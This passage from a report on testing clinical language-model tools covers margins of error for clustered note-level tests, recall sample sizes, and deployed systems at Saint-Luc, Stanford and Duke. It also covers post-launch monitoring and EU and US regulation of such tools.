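| 120 | 25 | 3,000 | 1,364 | 2.1 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,069 | 1.7 |

With 60 notes, doubling the labelling work from 1,500 concepts to 3,000 gains only 0.3 points. The effective number cannot exceed 60 / 0.05 = 1,200, however many concepts the clinicians label. They would do better to label only a randomly chosen part of each note and cover more notes.

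A hospital can estimate ρ from a small pilot. Once it has the full results, it can calculate the margin directly from how the errors fall within notes, with a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024):

SE² (clustered) = SE² (independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different concepts i and j from the same note. Each s is 1 if the model found the concept and 0 if it missed it, and s̄ is the average of the s values. If the model tends to find or miss concepts in the same note together, the products are mostly positive and the margin widens.

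Clustering can be far stronger than in the example. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ averages 0.90. Accounting for this clustering raises the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5, and none of the differences between closely ranked top models is statistically significant. The Pakistani study also used 60 test notes, and its confidence intervals are too narrow if they treat tokens as independent.

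A confidence interval for F1 needs a different method because F1 isn't a simple proportion. Anglin suggests drawing a random sample of people with replacement, then sampling from each person's texts, and repeating this about 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting F1 scores. Adding one made-up person with one result of each kind (a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection) keeps the interval from being too narrow in small samples. In a hospital test, notes or patients would take the place of people.

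The rarer a label is, the more notes a hospital needs to measure a model's recall on it. If an adverse drug event appears in every second note, 60 notes contain 30 cases. A model that finds 24 of them has a recall of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.90. Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points takes about 245 true cases, or 490 notes at this rate. A hospital could find more cases through pharmacy or incident reports, but it would miss unreported events, which may be harder for a model to detect.

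### What hospitals report about systems in use

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the University of Louvain's hospital in Brussels. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model, on the hospital's own server. For each question, a program retrieves up to 20 of the patient's documents and adds them to the prompt. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with the assistant, and more than half of the users used it at least once a week.

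These figures show that staff found the assistant worth using, but they don't measure its accuracy. Griot and colleagues say they set out to study adoption, not efficacy. Doctors may keep using a tool that saves them time even if some of its answers are wrong, particularly if they don't check them against the record.

Voluntary ratings are a poor measure of accuracy. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 5.8% of the assistant's answers. After the assistant opened to the whole hospital, the share fell below 1%, with 90 positive and 100 negative ratings. The negative ratings made up 53% of all ratings and about 0.5% of all answers, but neither figure is an error rate. A positive rating also doesn't mean the answer was right. One physician rated an answer positively but commented that it placed both steps of an eye operation on one muscle, when the surgeon had operated on two.

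Griot and colleagues suggest checking a systematic sample of conversations instead. Stanford has done something similar for ChatEHR, which answers questions from a patient's whole record. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to check ChatEHR's summaries for hallucinations, which are claims with no support in the record, and inaccuracies, which are claims the record contradicts.

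| | July 2025, pilot | September–December 2025, general use |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one unsupported claim | 44% | 50% |

This is the most useful evidence from a deployed system because it gives an error rate at two points in time. The rate didn't rise, but the measurements were only a few months apart, and the users changed from a pilot group of about 150 to more than 1,000 staff. The method also doesn't count omissions. The researchers found that most errors in the pilot summaries were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person or mistaken assumptions about the care plan.

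About two thirds of users' ratings for summarisation were positive, while an automated check found at least two unsupported claims in half of the sampled summaries. Although the rated and sampled summaries were different, the contrast suggests that doctors miss many errors or consider them minor.

Duke University's health system has a similar tool, Scout, which adds a citation to each claim. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users up to August 2026, but they didn't measure accuracy again. They cite an earlier randomised trial in which reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none fabricated. Even if the claims were independent, zero in 187 is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%.

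In Duke's local testing in April 2026, clinicians evaluating Scout's discharge summaries found that it sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The team instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, and later extended the rule to all users.

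### Testing again after launch

A model's accuracy can change after launch because the notes change, because the developer updates the model, or because the software that retrieves the notes breaks. The hospital needs different checks for each cause.

A hospital can rerun its original test notes on each new version of the model. Stanford does this for its seven automations, which carry out fixed tasks such as finding patients who might be suitable for hospice care. A language model can give different answers to identical input (*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*), so some variation between runs is random. Running each version several times helps separate this variation from a real change.

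To detect a change in how doctors write, the hospital needs to label new notes, because the old test notes can't reveal it. In the example above, comparing 60 old notes with 60 new ones gives a margin of error of 3.8 points on the difference, so a fall of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Stanford also periodically re-extracts some of its test patients' records and compares them with the originals, which can expose faults in retrieval.

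Between these tests, *TRIAGE* recommends watching signals that need no labels, such as changes in the input or in the model's confidence. If a model normally marks an adverse drug event in half of the notes, and that share falls to a fifth after the hospital starts using a new template, someone should read the notes.

Clinicians' reactions are useful but incomplete evidence of a model's accuracy. Clinicians agreed with Stanford's hospice automation on 81% of the patients it flagged, but that figure measures only precision. Measuring recall would require a sample of unflagged records.

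*Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that models trained for one task on one hospital's data will always degrade, because patients and outcomes change. A locally fine-tuned BERT model is one example. Many hospitals would not notice the decline, since only 58.1% of a national sample of American hospitals did any monitoring after installing AI in 2024, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

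### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for reporting medical studies of language models. It can help a hospital judge whether a published test resembles its own situation, but it doesn't require a local test. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that many described their data incompletely and few discussed practical deployment. *TRIAGE* cites the World Health Organization's emphasis on safety and accountability as support for monitoring a system throughout its life.

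The European Union's AI Act will impose legal duties on high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Amendments adopted on 29 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026) and in force by 29 July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) delayed the rules to these dates. The later date applies to medical devices, which remain in the high-risk category despite industry objections (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

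The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to make the medical device regulations the main framework for such products. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act include false positives, false negatives, results for patient subgroups, and how often doctors override the system.

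European device law already applies to some of these tools. The Brussels hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency that its assistant is an in-house medical device, meaning one that a hospital makes for its own use. The hospital must meet the applicable requirements for safety, performance and quality management.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates software whose intended use makes it a medical device. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* lists monitoring after release as one of four critical gaps in American regulation. Much of the oversight therefore depends on each hospital's own rules.

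Duke's rules apply to prompts that staff save for reuse. Before about five people may share a prompt, staff must test it on at least five patient cases, and it must succeed in more than 85% of them for accuracy, for completeness and for relevance. With five cases, that means all five. But a prompt that gives an inaccurate answer for one patient in five would still pass the accuracy test about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. For use by up to about 20 people, Duke requires at least 30 test runs and adds safety to the criteria. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds. By August 2026, staff had used 752 saved prompts, two of which had approval for the whole health system.
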